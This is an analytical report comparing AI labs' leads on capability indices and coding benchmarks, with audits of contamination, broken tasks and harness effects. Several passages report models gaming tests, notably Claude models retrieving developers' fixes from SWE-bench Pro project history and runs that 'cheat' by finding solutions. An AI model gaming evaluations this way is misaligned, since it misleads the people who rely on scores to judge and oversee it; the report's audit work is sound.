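OpenAI set ten of the 13 records, Google two and Anthropic one. The lab in first place set the next record 7 times out of 12, more than the half that the simplest step-by-step model predicts. But a lab that sets most of the records will often follow one of its own. If the same 13 records had come in random order, the leading lab would have set the next one 7.1 times on average. Estimating this from the sum of squared shares gives 7.5.

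OpenAI's results also suggest that leading did not help it innovate, since it set a smaller share of new records when ahead than when behind. OpenAI was in first place before 10 of the 12 later records and set seven of those 10. Google led before the other two, and OpenAI set both.

This is weak evidence against runaway competition, because the test could hardly have produced a striking result. With ten records for one lab, two for another and one for a third, the count has to fall between 6 and 10, whatever the order. The index can show that OpenAI was usually ahead, but not why. Its long dominance could reflect a lasting strength, such as more money or computing power, that did not come from being ahead.

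Adding the autumn's known leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, barely changes the count. With them included, the incumbent set 7 of 14 later records, compared with 7.6 expected from random order. If Fable 5.1 also set a record over the summer, the incumbent set 8 of 15, compared with 7.4 expected.

### Software on its own

Anthropic led the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified for most of the time between 22 October 2024 and the end of 2025. It never led the ECI, a general index, during that period, while OpenAI led the ECI for 396 of the 435 days.

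Epoch AI calculates a second score, SWE-ECI, for software alone. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the software benchmarks, choosing the value that brings predicted scores closest to actual ones. A model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two of these benchmarks. Fable 5's reported 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified is at the upper limit, so the best-known coding benchmark is nearly unusable for scoring the strongest models.

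A SWE-ECI of 160 means that a model does as well on software benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. If its general score is only 155, it is better at software than at other things, judged against other AI models and not by what people find difficult.

SWE-ECI cannot show whether AI has improved faster at software than at other work. Epoch AI rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as in the general index, so the two indices rise at about the same overall pace. Comparisons between two models, or between a lab's software and general scores, are still valid.

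Anthropic's models do better on this measure than on the general one. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude, including the recent ones. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores in mathematics, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

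In September 2026, the general and software indices had different leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on SWE-ECI, the software index. Astra's record mathematics score of 170 explains much of its overall lead. Switching from the general index to SWE-ECI shifts the gap by five points in Anthropic's favour, equal to about four months of progress.

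Lee's comparison covers one moment, so it cannot show when Anthropic's lead in software started or ended. This means the length of leads can be measured on the general index but not on SWE-ECI. The general index's dates can't be used for software either, because a general lead of two or three points, as OpenAI had for much of 2025, would be too small to make up for a difference like the one in September, though OpenAI's 5.8-point lead in April 2026 might have been enough.

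### An index of coding agents

Artificial Analysis tests models inside agents such as Claude Code and Codex. As of November, its Coding Agent Index had reached version 2.1, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* describes as the average of three benchmarks:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, the tester's own implementation of Cognition's benchmark, with 132 software engineering tasks
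- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 command-line tasks
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 technical questions

An agent's score on each task is its average over three attempts. Attempts that pass by cheating, for example by finding the solution instead of working it out, score zero. The three benchmarks have equal weight despite their different sizes, so a single Terminal-Bench task is worth half a point on the index, and two could decide a one-point lead.

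Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on 9 September, when GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code both scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index (2026). Opus 5 scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55, and Muse Spark 1.3, running in Meta's own agent, scored 54. Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 40% less than Fable 5.1.

The tie depended on which tests the index included. At the time, it used DeepSWE but not FrontierCode. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 62% on the technical questions and 68% on DeepSWE. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored far lower on the first two but beat Astra on DeepSWE with 72%. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 2.0, on which OpenAI was behind, according to Anthropic's figures.

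OpenAI's November models did not improve on their predecessors on the index. Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Astra level with GPT-6 Astra, although the newer model gained five points on the general index. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, because it left key facts out of its answers more often and lost 14 points on the technical questions. That loss alone would have lowered its index score by almost five points, so it must have improved on the two tests of practical coding.

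Anthropic was probably ahead in November, because OpenAI's best agent had not improved since the September tie, while Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with a stronger model and the index had added a test that suits Claude. But the September and November versions of the index differ too much to measure how much either lab gained or lost.

### How often each lab beats its own best score

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how often labs release better models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, to set a realistic delay in a simulation of the market for AI models. For each lab and benchmark, the paper averages the time between successive improvements on the lab's own highest score.

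| Lab | Benchmarks | Improvements | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 4.75 | 5.21 |

OpenAI has the shortest median gap between improvements on a benchmark, but its mean gap is longer than those of Anthropic, Google and xAI because it went a long time without improving on a few benchmarks. On coding benchmarks, the median gap across labs was 3.07 months, about the same as in other subjects. These figures measure how often a lab improved but not by how much, so a lab that ships many small updates looks faster than one that ships a few large ones.

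If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each improved at their median pace, one of the three would beat its own best score about once a month. A typical seven-week lead on the ECI would then last through one or two such improvements. At that pace, Anthropic and Google would have improved about four times between them during OpenAI's 200-day lead without catching up. OpenAI passed Google after only 16 days in April 2025 and 23 days that December, though it usually went two and a half months between improvements. OpenAI probably did not build those models in response, so Google's leads may have been short mainly because OpenAI's next release was already nearly ready.

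## Why independent coding benchmarks name different leaders

In late May 2026, which coding model ranked first depended on the benchmark. On DeepSWE, a new benchmark from the startup Datacurve, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54%. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 64.3% to 58.6%, according to the labs' own figures. Both benchmarks have a model change real open-source projects, then run hidden tests on the result.

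That season's Claude models also led on three other outside benchmarks. The MirrorCode scores below come from The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and the APEX-SWE scores come from Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work*. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the slightly later Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Claude |
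|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Add large features | 70% | 54% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make medium-sized repairs and additions | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| MirrorCode | Rebuild a whole program | 44% | 56% |
| APEX-SWE | Connect services and debug failures | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| FrontierCode, hardest 50 tasks | Write code that a maintainer would accept | 6.3% | 13.4% (Opus 4.8) |

### How SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE differ

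Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, where about a third of the tasks need a change of only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the histories of 41 actively maintained projects and leaves out the smallest changes. The remaining solutions average 107 lines of code across four files. As in SWE-bench Verified, solutions are graded by running the projects' own tests. These tests may expect particular function names, so people rewrote each task description to include the names and a list of requirements. For their 2025 results, Deng and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, SWE-agent.

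Scale AI published 731 of SWE-bench Pro's 1,865 tasks. It keeps another 858 private so that it can check later whether models have adapted too closely to the public ones. The other 276 come from private code bought from 18 startups. The open-source projects that supplied the rest use licences such as the GPL, which Deng and colleagues expected to deter labs from training on the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February.

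Datacurve instead wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, for 91 open-source projects in five languages. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that the solutions never became part of those projects, so a model can't have learned them from the public code. By Datacurve's count, a DeepSWE solution adds 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, but the instructions are less than half as long. For each task, Datacurve wrote a grading program that checks what the finished code does, regardless of how the model organised it. According to Epoch AI, every model works offline in the same minimal harness and attempts every task four times.

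The models' scores differed more on the larger tasks. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 scored 56%, also ahead of Opus 4.7.

Datacurve's review of the failed attempts suggests one reason. When a prompt required two parallel things, such as a feature that works both synchronously and asynchronously, Claude often built one and left out the other. About two thirds of the cases in which Claude missed a stated requirement followed this pattern. GPT-5.5 missed fewer stated requirements than any other model in the test.

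The shared harness may also have affected the result. It makes every model edit files through a command line, although OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with different editing tools. Datacurve acknowledges that this could keep some models from performing their best. DeepSWE also has no tasks in C++ or Java and few that involve finding a bug.

### Unreliable tests and a visible answer

Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and compared it with DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether the patches solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected a correct solution in 24% of cases and accepted a wrong one in 8.5%, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

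A valid solution can fail a benchmark's tests, as happened in one SWE-bench Pro task. The project's developers had reorganised a small internal function, and their test imported it by name. A model instead put the logic directly where the program needed it, so the function the test tried to import did not exist.

Errors like this lower every model's score and change the order only if they affect some models more than others. The second fault that Datacurve reported did affect the models unequally. SWE-bench Pro gave models a copy of each project that included its later history, which contained the developers' own solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 looked up that solution in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

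These lookups accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes. If the same share applied to Anthropic's published score of 64.3%, Opus 4.7 would have solved 52.7% of the tasks without lookups, less than GPT-5.5's 58.6%. It would still have led if it could have solved slightly more than half of the looked-up tasks unaided. These estimates are rough, because Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model and did not examine Anthropic's own runs. Still, Anthropic's spring lead on SWE-bench Pro is less secure than its size suggests.

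Datacurve and Scale AI both have commercial interests here, since Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark and Scale AI provides evaluation services to labs that it ranks. But Datacurve published its tasks and the full record of every run, so others can check its findings. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), another developer's report on a scientific AI model, describes changing SWE-bench Pro's official setup so that models could not read the answers in the project history.

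### The lead on DeepSWE after May

OpenAI's large lead on DeepSWE lasted about two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Datacurve revised the benchmark five days later. In the revised version, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Fable 5 scores 70% and GPT-5.5 now scores 67%. Datacurve gives margins of error of four and six points, so the two were effectively tied.

Part of GPT-5.5's drop came from the revision, in which Datacurve removed unreliable tests and started grading each solution in a separate, clean environment. The separate environment makes it harder for a model to interfere with the tests. Most scores moved by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

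OpenAI moved back ahead of Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, by 72.7% to 69.9% in figures OpenAI later published. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 75.2% and GPT-6 Astra second at 73.2%. The top five models came from four firms and were within three points of each other.

Senior SWE-bench, which counts a solution only if it is both correct and in good taste, produced a three-way tie in July (Snorkel AI, 2026). Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, but only 13 of these were the same for all three. Together, they solved 55 different tasks. A developer choosing among them could therefore get quite different results on a particular project despite their identical scores.

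### Rebuilding whole programs

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on DeepSWE, but Opus 4.7 won on much longer tasks in MirrorCode, so task length does not explain the DeepSWE result. Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, which also supported the benchmark with a grant, and neither organization sells a coding model.

In a MirrorCode task, the model must recreate an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI provides the documentation and some example tests, and lets the model run the original program any number of times. The model has to work out the structure of its own version. To pass, that version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones that make up about a third of the total. Epoch AI grades the code in an environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the code can't call it.

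One target was gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, though it falls short of a strict pass. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once.

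Most of the programs are open source, so models may have memorized parts of them during training. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, but it could explain part of a 12-point gap between two models.

Claude also led in Mercor's November results on ProgramBench, a similar benchmark. Given only a program and its documentation, Opus 5.5 rebuilt 20% of the 100 programs and GPT-6 Astra rebuilt 8%. Anthropic seems to have kept its advantage at this kind of work across several generations of models.

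### Code that a maintainer would accept

A model's code can pass tests and still be hard to maintain, and the model may also edit files unrelated to the task. Cognition built FrontierCode to catch these faults.

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and each task took over 40 hours. They also wrote the grading criteria and decided which were essential. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and any other solution earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Hidden tests check that the code works. The grading program also runs the model's own new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, and a language model reviews style and design. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and reports the average for the best setting.

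In one task, a model must create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line, so the maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch.

Claude led on all three of FrontierCode's difficulty levels in June. By autumn, OpenAI had almost caught up on version 1.1. That version gives a zero to any run that looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then compared the same models on a harder set of tasks.

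| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

The harder version mainly separated Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra grew from 1.3 points to 2.7, which could still be due to chance, while its lead over Gemini 4 Argon grew from 7.1 to 19.2. Version 2.0 requires changes to 67% more files on average and has 43% more essential criteria. Many of these criteria test thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Opus 4.7 tended to build only half of a paired feature, which would have lost it points here, so Anthropic may have reduced that weakness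 by October.

The head of research at Cognition, the maker of Devin, helped create FrontierCode and praised Fable 5 in Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* (2026). This gives Cognition some interest in how Claude performs, but Cognition also makes SWE-2, which fell from third to sixth in the table.

### Building and debugging

Mercor's APEX-SWE separates two kinds of work that most coding benchmarks mix. Half of its 200 tasks, called Integration, ask the model to build a working system from several services, such as a database, a mail server and a customer-records program. The other half, called Observability, ask it to find and fix a fault in a running system. Engineers hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal log messages (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering*). Tests and a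 language model grade the work. Mercor also licenses datasets for training AI models, and Cognition helped develop the benchmark.

In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led Integration with 52.7% and Opus 4.8 led Observability with 43.3%. Since the two halves count equally, the models' overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 was about 5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on Integration, which tests building systems, and about 14 points behind on Observability, which tests debugging them.

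Google's best result was even more uneven across task types. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first in Integration at 71.3%, and Opus 5.5 first in Observability at 69.8% and first overall at 67.6%. Argon missed the overall top five, whose lowest score was 58.9%, so it could have solved at most about 47% of the Observability tasks, which test debugging.

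The earlier results don't fit the conclusion that Claude is better at debugging and its rivals at building. In March, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex led Observability, and Opus 4.5 shared first place in Integration with GPT-5.4. The Integration lead later passed to Grok 4.5 and then to Opus 5, according to Mercor's *Model releases*. Claude's success at rebuilding whole programs also shows that "building" covers several skills.

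The overall ranking of two models can change without a new release. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Opus 5 scored 54.7% on APEX-SWE when it launched, while Fable 5 had 65.5%. In November, Mercor listed Opus 5 at 63.7% and Fable 5 at 58.9%. Different effort settings may explain part of the change, and Mercor's margins of error are about six points.

### Private company code

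Public projects may resemble a model's training data more than a company's own code does. In Scale AI's first results, from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 on public tasks by 42.7% to 41.8%, but GPT-5 led on startups' private code by 15.7% to 9.1%. Chance could explain the gap on the public tasks but is unlikely to explain the larger gap on private code.

Anthropic's Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the same set, so this didn't mean that OpenAI was generally better on private code. In June 2026, SWE-bench Pro still had several possible leaders. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* listed GPT-5.4 first on Scale AI's public leaderboard with 59.1% and Opus 4.6 first on the private code with 47.1%. Fable 5 had scored about 80% on the public tasks in Anthropic's own harness. These results came from different tasks, harnesses and sets of models.

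Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used production code that the company had licensed from other businesses. In one task, a model had to correct an invoicing system that had stopped charging tax. The fix had to handle each business's tax settings, exempt customers, and an outside service that sometimes rejected an address. Each model worked in its usual agent, such as Claude Code or Codex.

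Fable 5.1 finished first on Real-SWE in September with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 31.2%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, which each model attempted eight times, so Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by four successful runs out of 80. Repeating the tasks makes each result more reliable, but it doesn't make the ten tasks more representative of company software.

The gap between OpenAI's models is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2%, less than half Astra's score, although OpenAI's figures put the two within 1.4 points of each other on DeepSWE. Testing on private code may have revealed an improvement that did not show up on DeepSWE, but more tasks would be needed to be sure.

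SWE-rebench also avoids familiar code, by automatically collecting new tasks from GitHub. In its December 2025 results, Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, 57.6% to 56.5%. This matched the order Google had reported on the older SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified and found a different ranking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came first with 83.3%. Fable 5 scored 78.7%, down from 95.9% on the original tasks, though the new tasks may simply be harder. With only 50 tasks, a few more successes could have changed the ranking.

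### Several leaders in one month

The disagreement continued into November. This table gives the leading model and the best model from another firm on five of the benchmarks Mercor lists.

| Benchmark | Leader | Best model from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta), 75.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 73.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI), 59.6% | Claude Opus 5.5, 58.3% |
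| ProgramBench | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 20.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.0% |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta), 56.5% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 53.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek), 98.2% | Claude Opus 5, 96.2% |

Four firms each lead at least one benchmark, but only the lead on ProgramBench is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is equivalent to less than one task. Much of the apparent disagreement among benchmarks therefore comes from tests with too few tasks to separate nearly equal models.

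GDPx, a benchmark from the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, covers software engineering (SWE) and ten other fields, including law, biology and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, but its headline calls Astra "bad at SWE". The benchmark has only 206 tasks, about 19 per field, so it provides limited evidence about software alone. Still, the criticism of Astra is consistent with Anthropic's advantage in other software tests that autumn.

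### Score and cost

Fable 5 led DeepSWE's June results on score, and GPT-5.5 led on cost. Fable 5 averaged $21.63 per task and GPT-5.5 averaged $7.23. Running all 113 tasks once would cost about $2,440 with Fable 5 and $820 with GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 would solve three or four more of them, at about $480 for each extra solution. A developer could run GPT-5.5 three times for about the price of one Fable 5 attempt, but this helps only if the developer can tell which attempt succeeded.

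In Snorkel AI's three-way tie, GPT-5.6 Sol's output cost $0.99 per task, compared with $1.80 for Opus 5 and $2.98 for Fable 5. OpenAI's advantage on FrontierCode in June was harder to judge, because GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the text that Opus 4.8 did but scored less than half as much on the hardest tasks. By October, Opus 5.5 had the best quality on FrontierCode 2.0, and Cognition singled out GPT-6.1 Sol for its performance relative to its cost.

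Benchmarks also limit the cost of running a model, which matters most for long tasks. Epoch AI notes that many allow only $1 to $10 per attempt, whereas one MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Under a small budget, a model's ability to keep making progress over a long session adds little to its score.

The highest-scoring model can cost less to run than a lower-scoring one. Vals AI tested how well models translate existing programs into another programming language, including old COBOL systems into Java. GPT-6 Astra led with 67.7% at about $44 per test, while Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5% at about $61.

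## Tests of the benchmarks: contamination, faulty tasks and the effect of the harness

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, new models that took first place on SWE-bench Verified led the best rival by a median of about 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 tasks. Researchers have since checked the tasks and measured how much a score depends on the harness and the computer used for the test. Several of the effects they found are larger than that margin.

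### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI explained on 23 February 2026 why it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 2025, Brand and Denain had put the error rate at only 5% to 10%, after checking 40 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judging 14 of them invalid.

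In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests covered more than the description did. For example, one sympy task describes a single fault in a function, but its tests come from a fix for three faults.

The faulty tasks could have decided which model led at the end of 2025, because models passed some of them and may not have passed the same number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score, and it finished the year only 0.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 passed 37 or more such tasks, GPT-5.2 was ahead on the rest of the benchmark. OpenAI gives no figure for Opus 4.5, so we don't know whether the faulty tasks changed the leader.

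Faulty tasks became a bigger problem as scores rose. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks in June 2026, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

### Memorised solutions

When a test requires a name that the task description does not give, a model can still pass by guessing the name, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered the parameter name `edit_only`, which the tests for a Django task require. It wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1.

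OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the code that the developers had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

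Since OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, nobody can use this experiment to correct the scores. Contamination could have changed which lab held the narrow leads of 2025.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for the same problem. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, and Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the comparison models on three versions of SWE-bench, however strict the filter. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the filter would be less likely to catch a patch in which only one parameter name came from memory.

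Testing models on new tasks avoids the need to detect memorisation. SWE-rebench's February 2026 edition used GitHub issues filed since the start of that year. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* points out that the top six models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on these new tasks, and suggests that contamination had hidden the difference. But AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that the edition had only 57 tasks, so a six-point spread could easily be luck. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4%. Opus 4.6 had also been slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, so these results are no evidence that its lead there came from memorised answers.

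### Broken tasks and visible answers in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but it withdrew that advice later in 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them for review. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 to be broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, as in the older benchmark, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

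There are enough broken tasks to cast doubt on OpenAI's own lead that spring. In March, GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6, or about 31 tasks, and the broken tasks could account for the whole lead. The broken tasks are very unlikely to account for Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 in June, which was more than 150 tasks. Fable 5 would have had to pass at least 150 more of them than GPT-5.5 did, out of 249 at most.

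Datacurve's audit raised a different doubt about SWE-bench Pro, because it found Claude models looking up the developers' solutions in the project history. Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding models, found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8's lead grew from 12 points to 19.

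Cursor's figures also make Anthropic's April lead with Opus 4.7 look more believable than Datacurve's audit alone would suggest. About 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score came from tasks whose fixes it had looked up, but it lost only 14 points without those fixes. If it still solved the other tasks, it must have solved about three quarters of the looked-up ones by itself. Opus 4.7 needed to solve slightly more than half of its own looked-up tasks by itself to stay ahead of GPT-5.5. However, Opus 4.8 is a stronger model, and Opus 4.7 may have depended more on the answers.

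### Patches that maintainers would reject

Some patches pass SWE-bench Verified's tests but break something else. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. Brand and Denain cite research in which some passing patches failed the project's full test suite.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR told them not to mark a patch down for lacking new tests.

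The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had originally accepted, and approved 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model doing as well as the human developers would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their test scores.

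A uniform drop would not affect who leads, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, so a difference in quality could easily put Opus 4 ahead. The maintainers' standard might also have kept Anthropic in first place in August 2025, when GPT-5 overtook Claude Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points. However, METR didn't test Opus 4.1, and GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the study. METR also gave the models no feedback, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults.

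A higher score may also help developers less than it seems to. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Many of the additional patches solved the problem, but the maintainers found the code poorly written.

### Memory limits and other running conditions

Coding agents install software and run programs during a test, so a computer with too little memory can make them fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running the same Claude model in the same harness under six sets of resource limits. The model scored six points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended resources strictly enforced.

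The gain had two causes. With strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of technical errors, often because the system shut down a program that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits cut these errors to 2.1%, but the score rose no more than chance could explain, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits added almost four more points, because the model could use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install many data-analysis packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but a small one runs out before they write any code. Other models code the mathematics themselves and succeed on either machine.

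Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks. Still, in five of the twelve cases where a model took first place on SWE-bench Verified up to the end of 2025, it led by less than that. Memory would make this much difference between labs only if their computers differed as much as Anthropic's two extremes, but labs rarely publish these details. Anthropic advises treating leads of less than three points with suspicion unless the set-ups match. That would apply to its own 1.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench in February 2026, which lasted less than a day. GPT-5.3-Codex then took first place by 12 points, twice the largest effect that Anthropic measured.

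Competition on Terminal-Bench 2.0 later became close. Snorkel AI reports that the top ten entries, each a combination of harness and model, scored between 77.3% and 84.7%, a range only slightly wider than Anthropic's six points. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks in May, some of which had failed because of mismatched resources. Several tasks that no model had previously solved became solvable.

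Chance also affects scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 runs.

### The same model in another harness

The harness can affect a score more than the choice of model does. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's harness, compared with the 76.3% that OpenAI had announced. That 8.3-point gap is more than three times the median margin between labs. Epoch AI notes that an upgrade to its harness in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so its results for the same model from before and after the upgrade may not be comparable.

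Vals AI tested models in a harness with only a command line and found a similar gap for GPT-5.1. The table compares Vals AI's results with the labs' own, in order of release.

| Model | Lab's own score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
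| GPT-5.3-Codex | none | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

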